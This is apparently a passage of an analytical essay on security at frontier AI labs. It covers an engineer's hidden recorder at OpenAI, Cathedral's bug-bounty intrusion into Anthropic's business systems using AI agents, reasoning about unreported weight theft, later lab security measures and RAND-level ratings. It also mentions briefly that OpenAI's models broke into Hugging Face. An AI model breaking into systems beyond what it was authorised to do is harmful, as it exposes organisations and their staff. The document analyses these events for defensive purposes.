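A government's attempt to recruit an engineer and its later help when he is in trouble are consistent with espionage, but also with ordinary recruitment and consular help. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting as a Saudi agent. On 24 November a magistrate judge granted him release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyer had said in a motion that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrongly treating the investigation as finished.

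The next day they asked a judge to send him back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that the court would hear the request on 3 December. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), investigators say they found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, many of which may contain trade secrets and at least one of which involved representatives of a foreign government. They also say they found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. If these claims are accurate, he was collecting information systematically, but they don't establish for whom.

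The case is mixed evidence about OpenAI's security. Lacsina reports in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* that staff found the device within about two days, and that OpenAI reported it to the FBI and dismissed the employee. By contrast, the company had kept a breach from the FBI in 2023. But if prosecutors are right about the dozens of recordings, staff had missed most of what was going on. A product engineer with a thumb-sized circuit board and no access to the room would have been able to listen to the company's leaders, and an employee working for Chinese intelligence could presumably have done the same. That supports Aschenbrenner's view that getting at the labs' secrets is easy for someone who already has a staff badge, though it doesn't show how easily a spy could get one.

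### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that the labs kept sensitive material on "easily hackable SaaS services", commercial software that a company rents and uses over the internet. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, reported that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems through such software. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government and business.

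Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. Its AI agents took less than twelve hours to find a way in through weaknesses in products that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. These details come from 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post story based on a draft of Cathedral's report.

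Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems and saw some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they did not reach customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the weights, and that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Anthropic also said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

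The two companies largely agree on the route Cathedral took but disagree about its significance. In its draft, Cathedral called the result a wake-up call about the defences of America's most vulnerable technology assets. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not truthfully disclosed everything it did. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum. Each company had something to gain from its version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

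The Post asked Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is a risk for everyone, but that Anthropic had been careless in managing its suppliers. His judgement is the most useful of the three because he was not a party to the dispute.

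Anthropic's business systems were open to the same sort of attack as an ordinary technology company's, which is close to what Aschenbrenner alleged. Its models were apparently better protected, since the direct attack failed. That second finding is less certain because Cathedral says it deliberately held back once inside. A hostile intruder would have searched the Slack messages for passwords and used the personnel records to impersonate colleagues, and the test doesn't show how far that would have led.

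Cathedral's success is also better evidence about lab security in 2026 than in 2024. Its agents could search for weaknesses far faster than a small human team, and such tools were not available when Aschenbrenner wrote. A lab could have considerably improved its defences in those two years and still become easier to break into.

The Slack conversations resemble the forum posts that a hacker took from OpenAI three years earlier. In both cases the outsider could read what staff wrote about the models but apparently did not reach the models themselves. This fits Aschenbrenner's view that the secrets needed protection sooner than the weights. He also predicted that a key breakthrough would pass to China, which neither case shows.

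### What the absence of a public case can show

None of these four incidents is a theft of weights by the Chinese state, though there are lesser signs of interest. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and warned that state-backed actors might put pressure on existing staff. The false applicants need not be Chinese, since North Korea also places workers at American companies this way, largely to collect their wages. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a China-aligned group posed as an Anthropic employee in phishing emails, but its targets were policy experts, not technology.

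A sceptic might conclude that China has probably not stolen a frontier model, since such a theft would be enormous news. The strength of this argument depends on how often successful thefts become public, and a purely illustrative calculation shows how much.

Suppose someone who hasn't yet checked the news thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a theft has occurred. Out of 100 such cases, 50 would involve a theft. If one theft in five becomes public, 10 of those 50 would be reported and 40 would stay secret. If the person then finds no reports, the remaining possibilities are the 40 cases with a secret theft and the 50 with no theft. The chance of a theft is therefore 40 out of 90, or 44 per cent, only slightly lower than before. If four thefts in five become public, only 10 would stay secret, and the chance falls to 10 out of 60, or 17 per cent.

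If *p* is the starting probability of a theft and *d* is the share of thefts that become public, the probability of a theft when none has become public is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). This assumes nobody reports a theft that did not happen. The table gives the results for three starting probabilities.

| Starting probability of a theft | After silence, if one theft in five becomes public | After silence, if four in five become public |
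|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% |

If few thefts become public, the absence of a reported theft barely changes people's estimates of whether one happened. Even if four in five became public, someone who was nearly certain of a theft at first would still think one more likely than not.

Nobody knows the value of *d*. It is the share of thefts that the company or the government notices, multiplied by the share of those that become public. If they notice half of all thefts and 40 per cent of those become public, *d* is one in five. For *d* to reach four in five, both shares have to be high, for example about 90 per cent each.

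The four known cases suggest that both can be well below that. OpenAI's executives told staff about the forum breach, but the public heard nothing for about fifteen months, until two people spoke to a reporter. If Aschenbrenner is right, Ding gave himself away by promoting his Chinese companies. OpenAI's staff found the recorder because it was a physical object in a room they used. Cathedral wanted people to know, because its aim was to draw attention to the labs' weaknesses. A competent intelligence service would avoid publicity and leave fewer clues, so the share for state thefts is probably lower than for thefts in general. These cases cannot give an estimate, though, because they include only incidents that became public.

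The longer labs go without a reported theft, the stronger the evidence that none occurred, because the American government regularly indicts Chinese hackers by name, and defectors and leaks can expose an operation years later. A thief also has to use a stolen model to benefit from it, and a Chinese model that behaved just like an American one would attract attention. But the resemblance could come from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, rather than from theft.

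Disclosure may also become more common because Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Listed American companies must report cyberattacks, but only those they have noticed and judge material to investors. The attorney general can delay a report on national security grounds.

The lack of reported thefts doesn't support the worst claims either. The nightly downloads Andreessen describes would go unreported if nobody detected them, but there would also be no reports if no thefts were happening. Someone who thinks such thefts are likely needs other reasons, such as the labs' known weaknesses and China's record against comparable targets.

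## What the labs reportedly changed after June 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added a good deal of security since Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, and several of the new measures closely match his complaints. Anthropic described its main changes in its own report. Most public information about OpenAI's changes comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times.

| Lab | Date | Change | How the public knows |
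|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2024 | Retired general Paul Nakasone joins the board | Company announcement |
| OpenAI | March 2025 | Continuous simulated attacks by an outside firm; higher rewards for reporting flaws | Company announcement |
| OpenAI | By July 2025 | Dane Stuckey, formerly of Palantir, becomes chief information security officer | Public appointment |
| OpenAI | By July 2025 | Information tenting, offline systems, deny-by-default internet access, fingerprint scanners, stricter staff vetting | Unnamed sources |
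| OpenAI | August 2025 | Aristedes Mahairas becomes head of corporate security | Public appointment |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | A quarter of production engineers move to security work | Unnamed source; the company later gave a similar figure |
| OpenAI | By November 2026 | Hires from the CIA; turnstiles and separate office areas | Unnamed source |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | ASL-3 security standard for model weights | Company report |
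| Anthropic | 2025 | National security advisory council | Company announcement |
| Anthropic | By November 2026 | "Internal risk" staff from the intelligence agencies | Unnamed source |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Warning to investors about applicants with false identities | Securities filing |
| Meta | By November 2026 | Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff | Unnamed source |

A "by" date is when the press reported a measure, which the company may have introduced much earlier. No row is based on an outside inspection. The closest thing to one is a set of security reviews that reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

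### OpenAI's tents, networks and doors

Nakasone ran the National Security Agency (NSA) until February 2024. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* reports that OpenAI appointed him partly to help protect ChatGPT from cyberthreats. He also sits on the company's Safety and Security Committee. Directors can question management and approve budgets, but they don't implement security measures themselves, so the appointment is better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than of its defences. It also meant that an employee who sent the board a memo about Chinese spying after June 2024, as Aschenbrenner had in 2023, would have had a former NSA director among the readers.

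In July 2025, the Financial Times reported the most substantial changes. Under "information tenting", OpenAI's staff need clearance for each project they work on. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that while OpenAI was developing its reasoning model o1 in 2024, only employees with clearance could discuss it in shared office space. Tenting also isolated code and data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). This directly addresses Aschenbrenner's complaint that the labs had no separation between projects.

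Tenting limits the damage one disloyal employee can do. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab has ten secret projects and 1,000 employees, one of whom is a spy. If everyone can open everything, the spy gets all ten projects. If each project's tent holds only 50 people and the spy is a random employee, they have a 5 per cent chance of being in any given tent and get half a project on average. Real spies aren't random, because their handlers will steer them towards the most valuable tent, and tenting doesn't stop people from stealing the project they work on.

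It is unclear how much the tents covered. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story drawing on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, reports that the company stored most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access to the code could read technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, and much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's density and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through it.

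OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains neither model weights nor critical details of its models. One of the five sources agrees that the company has restricted access to sensitive work. The reports of shared code and of restricted access can both be true if OpenAI limited access to a few prized projects, such as o1, and left much of its other code open to its engineers. In that case, it has addressed the complaint about separation for its best-guarded work but only partly for the rest.

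The July 2025 measures also make it harder to get data out of the company. OpenAI's internal systems cannot reach the internet unless someone has approved the connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. This deny-by-default rule hampers a hacker who has already broken in, because stolen files have to leave by a route that the company has approved and can watch. A similar rule at Google might have stopped Linwei Ding's uploads if it had covered employees' laptops. It would not stop someone from photographing or memorizing what is on a screen.

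OpenAI has also taken some machines off the internet, which protects them from remote attackers but not from someone in the building. Summaries of the Financial Times story differ on how much is offline. SiliconANGLE refers to portions of the infrastructure, while McKay writes that OpenAI keeps its most sensitive technology offline. OpenAI cannot keep everything valuable offline, because it has to run its released models on servers that customers can reach.

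Fingerprint scanners now control entry to some office areas. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also describes enhanced staff vetting, which responds to Aschenbrenner's complaint that labs did almost no background checks. Vetting works best against people who have something to hide when they apply, such as a false CV or a second employer, and is much less effective against an honest recruit whom a foreign government later bribes or threatens. The recording-device case suggests that physical controls also have gaps.

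Mahairas, who took over corporate security at OpenAI in August 2025, had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin. OpenAI has since recruited from the CIA as well. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services approach and pressure people, and a software company is unlikely to have that experience. OpenAI also now puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules.

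OpenAI also pays outsiders to look for weaknesses. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) announced that the security firm SpecterOps was running continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. OpenAI also raised its top reward for reporting a flaw from $20,000 to $100,000. But it initially dismissed several flaws that independent researchers had found, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Straits Times. OpenAI says it now acts promptly on such reports.

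One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. OpenAI later said that 25 per cent of its product engineers had taken part in a "sprint" to find and fix weaknesses, which was probably the same effort. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced another sprint on 2 November, this time with researchers from Cathedral Systems, apparently the startup that had recently broken into Anthropic's business systems. A company is unlikely to take a quarter of its engineers off other work unless it thinks it has a lot to fix.

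### What Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a tier in the company's own policy on what protections its models need. ASL-3 is not equivalent to SL3, which is a level on RAND's separate scale. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main measures among more than 100 new controls.

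One reported change is two-party control. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A hacker who has taken over one employee's account therefore still needs a colleague's approval. The measure is less effective against a trusted engineer who can think of a plausible reason.

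Anthropic considers its limits on outgoing data more experimental. They rely on the large size of the weights. Anthropic did not publish its limits, so the speeds here are hypothetical. An attacker sending out one gigabyte per second could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. A cap of one megabyte per second would extend this to more than eleven days, giving the security team time to notice. Even then, a 100-kilobyte document explaining a new training method would get out in a tenth of a second. The limits therefore protect weights but do almost nothing for algorithmic secrets, which Aschenbrenner thought were the more urgent problem.

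The other main controls are closer to ordinary good practice. Company laptops run only approved programs, which blocks less sophisticated malware. Some changes to important code need extra reviews, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, which would make it harder for an intruder to insert a back door. These measures address the complaint about weak basic security, and Anthropic says it copied many of them from other security-conscious organisations.

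The company called the data limits "preliminary" and expected them to make theft very difficult only "over time". It also planned to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them, so both existed in May 2025. It had committed to having 5 to 10 per cent of its staff work on security, and reached 5.2 per cent by including "security-adjacent" jobs.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, whether with new hacking methods or through an employee. Anthropic therefore never claimed that ASL-3 would stop a determined Chinese operation, and it said in its announcement that the controls are mainly for sophisticated non-state attackers.

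The exclusion follows from the standard's purpose. Anthropic adopted the standard because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reasoned that the model would add little to a capable state's ability to do harm. That may be right about weapons of this kind, but it does not address Aschenbrenner's worry about a state that wanted to overtake the United States in AI.

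ASL-3 also excludes more insiders than the word "sophisticated" suggests. Anthropic counts an insider as sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access, regardless of their skill at theft. The standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no such access, and excludes the employees best placed to take the weights. Two-party control still applies to these employees, but Anthropic does not claim it would stop them. RAND, by contrast, expects a company at SL3 to defend against insiders.

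Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, days before it activated the standard. In its record of changes, Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision and said the policy had until then explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A critic could argue that the company weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. In its defence, Anthropic published both the change and the definitions, which made it possible for outsiders to raise this criticism.

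Anthropic's other measures deal with people. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt. The council can advise on threats and help the company reach officials in Washington, but it doesn't guard anything. Anthropic also recruited "internal risk" staff from the intelligence agencies to watch its own employees, and they are probably more useful against spies. The company told the Financial Times that it has strict vetting and monitors staff for insider risk.

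The warning about false identities in Anthropic's securities filing is modest evidence that this vetting works, since the company must have caught some of the applicants to know about them, though it cannot know how many it missed. Anthropic wrote that it had already "been" a target, so the warning is a statement of fact and not just one of the conceivable risks that companies have a legal incentive to list in such filings.

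### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta employees outside the Superintelligence Lab cannot enter its Menlo Park building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This keeps most of the company's workforce away from the lab's conversations and whiteboards, but it does not protect against a spy on the lab's own staff. The restriction is a marked change from 2024, when Meta was giving its models away and had little reason to guard the weights.

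Google DeepMind is the hardest of the four to judge, because reports of new precautions have mostly covered its competitors. Google may have had less to add if its security was already the best, but it is unclear how fully it has fixed the monitoring weakness that Ding exploited.

### The cost to work

OpenAI's employees found tenting difficult at first. SiliconANGLE reports that the barriers made it harder for teams to collaborate and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, adding that OpenAI later began clearing more people for only the particular things they needed. This was probably better for both security and work, because an all-or-nothing system encourages managers to give people access to everything.

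Anthropic says its extra code reviews did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helps check routine changes. That is plausible, although the company has an interest in praising its own product. It did not say how much time staff lose to the other controls.

Reuters' sources described other drawbacks. Security work takes up engineers' time and might have complicated the two companies' plans to sell shares, and a fairly open research culture helps attract staff and encourages creative work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest adversaries. The New York Times reported that when two employees warned in 2026 that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible so that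 the models could come out on time. Aschenbrenner had complained of the same priorities about two years earlier.

### Whether the essay caused any of this

According to McKay, OpenAI's changes began quietly in the summer of 2024, just after the essay came out. But some of the work was older. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), dated 3 May, proposed six security measures to protect advanced AI. A safety update from about the same time, reposted in Moomoo's *OpenAI unveils top 10 security measures after core security team disbanded*, claimed that OpenAI already limited access to training environments and valuable algorithmic secrets to people who needed it.

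OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) on 5 June, one day after the essay. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI said that several people had to approve access to unreleased weights and that it restricted the traffic leaving its systems. Such controls take more than a day to build, so work on them probably began before the essay appeared. They also count somewhat against the startup comparison, at least for weights, because an average young technology company has nothing similar. But these are OpenAI's own claims, and the people who spoke to Reuters recalled much looser security at the company.

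Anthropic had publicly discussed two-party control in July 2023. That same month, it joined OpenAI, Google, Meta and others in promising the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. OpenAI (2025) used almost the same words when it reported on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND had also published an interim version of their report on model weights in 2023.

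OpenAI also had direct evidence of Chinese interest by October 2024. It disclosed that a suspected China-based group had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent customer-support emails to its staff to try to trick them (Fiegerman, 2024, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*). This would probably worry the company more than an essay by someone it had fired.

The people who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 attributed OpenAI's tighter security mainly to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a rival model that January. The episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", one person close to its security team said. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which tenting and fingerprint scanners cannot prevent because it requires no break-in. OpenAI added separate safeguards against it. If DeepSeek also sped up the rest of the security programme, it probably did so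 by alarming OpenAI's leaders about Chinese competition. DeepSeek's release cannot have started the programme, because OpenAI was already tenting o1 in 2024.

OpenAI denied that it was responding to any specific incident. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, a spokesperson said the company was "investing heavily" in security and privacy because it wanted to lead the industry. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was also responding to American officials' warnings about industrial espionage, particularly by China. This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, which avoids admitting that anything had gone wrong, but it fits the dates reasonably well.

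Ordinary business reasons could have produced many of the same measures. Anthropic and Google would have wanted to know how o1 worked as much as any foreign government, and restricting the project to a "tent" of approved staff helps protect it from both. OpenAI was a $300 billion company by mid-2025, and companies of that size usually have turnstiles and a head of corporate security whether or not they are worried about Chinese espionage. The changes in 2026 have more obvious triggers. OpenAI reassigned its engineers in August, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, and announced the second sprint a few weeks after the recording-device arrest.

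No one quoted in these accounts credits Aschenbrenner, and OpenAI publicly rejected his description of its security. In a longer version of her July 2024 statement, which Silicon UK printed, Liz Bourgeois specifically addressed his comments about the forum breach. She said OpenAI had dealt with it and told the board before he joined, which also supports the view that his memo followed a different incident. Companies sometimes fix problems they deny having, so the essay may still have had some influence.

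His 2023 memo could influence OpenAI more directly than the essay, because he gave it to people who could change the company's priorities. But according to Reuters' sources, other employees had been raising similar concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, arguing that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information relatively easily. The essay may have added to this pressure by making the complaint public, but OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have made most of the known changes without it.

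## How the labs' security has been rated

The only lab security rating Aschenbrenner cites is for Google DeepMind, which he says admitted to being at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. His source, version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024), contains no such admission. It sets out five levels of protection for model weights and labels the lowest "Status quo", which Aschenbrenner took to be Google's description of its own security.

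| Google's level in 2024 | Main protection | RAND level Google thought comparable |
|---|---|---|
| 0, status quo | Multifactor login, basic access controls, secure development standards, simulated attacks | None given |
| 1 | Locked-down storage for models; models in development kept apart from those in use | About 3 |
| 2 | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the weights alone, with some exceptions | 3 to 4 |
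| 3 | The core team works only on hardened computers with detailed logs | About 4 |
| 4 | People generally cannot reach the weights at all; specialised hardware protects them | About 5 |

The inference is natural because a company writing about its own plans would normally use "status quo" for where it stands, and Google presented the other levels as measures it might apply once a model became dangerous enough. Another reader drew the same conclusion in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and was somewhat disappointed, having assumed that Google was already at about level 2 or 3. But Google describes level 0 as "industry standard" controls, so it may have meant the industry's status quo. It could also have already had several level 1 measures in place, because the table lists options rather than existing measures.

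Even if Google was at level 0, its security was not necessarily as weak as a startup's. Google matched its level 1 to RAND's third security level (SL3), so level 0 covers everything below about SL3. That includes both a young company with little more than multifactor login and a company that follows best practice everywhere and has reached SL2. Aschenbrenner describes level 0 as "only the most banal and basic measures", which is a fair description of multifactor login but less so of simulated attacks. Google was probably below SL3 in 2024, as his reading implies and Linwei Ding's theft also suggests.

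Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, replaces this scale with RAND's numbers and adds a level called 2+. This level is SL2 plus protection against insiders and against well-funded attackers without state backing. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response.

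Google recommends a security level for each dangerous model ability. It considers level 2+ enough for a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. It acknowledges that a well-resourced state might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but thinks stronger security would probably slow innovation too much to be worthwhile, since defenders could adapt after a theft. Aschenbrenner would presumably reject that tradeoff, though he would agree that a model able to automate AI research needs the most protection.

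These are recommendations for the whole industry. Google doesn't state its own level, saying only that its overall security "may commonly exceed" what it recommends. It can also approve a model without reaching the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better. If every leading lab reasoned this way, they could all stay at the same low level and cite each other as justification. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomes the 2+ level but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

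### The reviews reported in December 2026

The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic come from outside the companies. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both at or just below SL3, the RAND level meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with the matter, and adds that Reuters could not independently verify it and that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

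Some retellings state the rating more strongly than the original wording. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below" level 3 in the body of the article, but the summary above it puts both companies below a "required" level 3. The phrase "at or just below" leaves open the possibility that one of the companies has reached SL3, and a lab just below that level might be missing one control or several. RAND's levels are also not requirements, and Google quotes RAND's warning that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

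Brianna Rosen, who has examined how well the two companies protect themselves and once served on the National Security Council staff, told the Financial Times that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this was well below what they needed against a state as capable as China. Her account is slightly harsher than that of the two unnamed people, because it rules out that either company has reached the level. It may not be separate confirmation, though, because she may have based her view on the same reviews or taken part in them.

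According to Mehta, Rosen thinks the labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees reach sensitive information. She accepts that this could slow their work on new models. Her list is close to what RAND asks for above SL3, so it goes beyond fixing any gaps at SL3.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thinks the labs' spending on security does not match what they say about the dangers of their models, and that they "could do a lot more". Her complaint is closest to Aschenbrenner's about the priorities of OpenAI's leaders. It concerns effort and does not place the labs on the scale, because a lab at any level could be doing much less than it should.

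### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic disputed how the Financial Times described the assessments. According to Faisal, Anthropic said RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

This objection is serious because outsiders can't see much of what separates SL2 from SL3, such as how many people can read the weights, what the software lets them copy, and whether anybody responds to an alarm at night. A reviewer who has to rely on public documents, interviews and former employees will miss any good defence that Anthropic has kept secret.

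But a reviewer without access can also be too generous, by crediting the company for a control that works less well than it sounds. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its new controls still had exceptions and ways around them, which an outsider could not count. The objection is therefore a reason to trust the rating less, but not to think it is too low. It also applies only to Anthropic, since the reviewers may have had more or less access to OpenAI.

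The reported rating is about what one would infer from Anthropic's own policy. Its ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups and corporate spies, the main threat that SL3 addresses, but not the well-placed insiders whom SL3 also covers. A company that did only what ASL-3 promises would be just short of SL3. Anthropic may do more than it promises, and controls such as two-party approval do hinder insiders, but nothing in the published standard would place it at SL4.

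### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic made the more important admission four months earlier, in its *Risk Report* of August 2026. According to Faisal, the company described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using new "zero-day" attack chains as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a chain combines several flaws to get from an ordinary entry point to something valuable. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the standard of protecting against these attackers, and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

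The August statement goes further than the exclusion in the 2025 standard, because Anthropic now says that it falls short of a level of security it wants to reach. A company can exclude a threat because it has not tested its defences against it, or because it thinks the threat is someone else's problem, and the defences might still hold.

This is better evidence than the reviews because Anthropic has full access to its own systems and had a strong incentive to look secure in August, three months before it sold shares to the public. Its claim about the rest of the industry is weaker, since it cannot inspect OpenAI's or Google's defences and benefits from saying that nobody else does better. The claim is still plausible, because RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could reach the highest level.

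The August report also gives three reasons why protecting weights is getting harder, according to a summary for security professionals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026):

- Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, so there are more places to attack.
- AI models improve faster than defences do, and attackers can use the models.
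- Stolen weights become more attractive as the company closes off other ways to get at its models' abilities, for instance by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder.

Measures against distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers, are worth having but could increase the number of attempts to steal the weights. A Chinese company that can cheaply train its model on Claude's answers has little need to steal Claude's weights. If Anthropic makes distillation expensive, theft becomes more attractive by comparison.

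Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights. They include the ones it announced in 2025, as well as hourly logins for people with powerful cloud accounts, restrictions on where in the cloud files can be stored, and a block on sensitive operations from unapproved locations. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without indicating which six. This is sensible because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but it severely limits what an outsider can conclude. Suppose a reviewer thinks the case for SL3 depends on two of the controls, such as two-party approval and the limits on outgoing data. If the six controls with caveats were distributed at random, the chance that neither of these two has one would be 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13 per cent. Some of the caveats may be trivial, but the reviewer cannot tell from the public version whether they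 are.

In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". An SL3 rating of the controls on paper would not reflect such errors, which come from how people carry out the controls.

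Version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy recommends RAND's SL4 for AI developers generally, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If the reviews are right, Anthropic's own security is at least one level below SL4.

### How a reviewer arrives at a number

A reviewer can rate a lab on RAND's scale in two ways, which can give different results. One is to check which of RAND's benchmarks, the concrete measures listed for each level, the lab has in place. The other is to judge whether the lab meets the level's goal, which is to stop a particular class of attacker. Google says it follows RAND's goals and not its benchmarks. This lets Google use better measures than the ones RAND thought of, but makes its level harder for anyone else to check.

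Google's level 2+ is meant to address insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, roughly the people RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop. But Google places it below its own level 3, which adds measures to prevent any one person from reaching the weights alone and to stop data from leaving. One reviewer might therefore rate a lab with good 2+ security as SL3 because of the attackers it is built to resist, while another might rate it as SL2 because it lacks those controls. The rating "at or just below SL3" could easily cover such a disagreement.

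The most direct way to check whether a lab meets the goal is to attack it. Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic was a partial test, but its failed attack on Anthropic's own software lasted only several days, while RAND's OC3 attackers have months. AI agents may get much more done in a few days than people would, so it is unclear how close the test came to the SL3 standard. The test also did not target the model weights.

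A single rating for a whole company also hides differences in security within it. EconoTimes points out that the reported level applies to the labs and not to their models, and a lab may guard its strongest unreleased model much better than an old one. The weights are also stored in more than one place. Suppose a lab keeps copies in ten data centres, nine of them at SL4 and one at SL2. The average is 3.8, but a thief who can choose where to attack only has to get past SL2 security. A reviewer should therefore rate the lab by its least protected copy, which requires knowing where all the copies are.

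*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online post, argues that Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and that this must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose machines run its models. On this reading, Anthropic's rating depends partly on how well its cloud providers control their own staff. The argument rests on an interpretation of Anthropic's policy, and the post does not report a theft. A reviewer who looked only at Anthropic could miss this dependence, and the argument is harder to dismiss because Anthropic itself worries about providers with uneven security.

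The reported ratings also cover only model weights. They leave out discoveries made with the models, such as a method for breaking a code, which a spy could use without having the model. On 2 December, the week of the Financial Times story, the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the cryptography that protects much of the world's data, according to Faisal.

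### The startup comparison after the ratings

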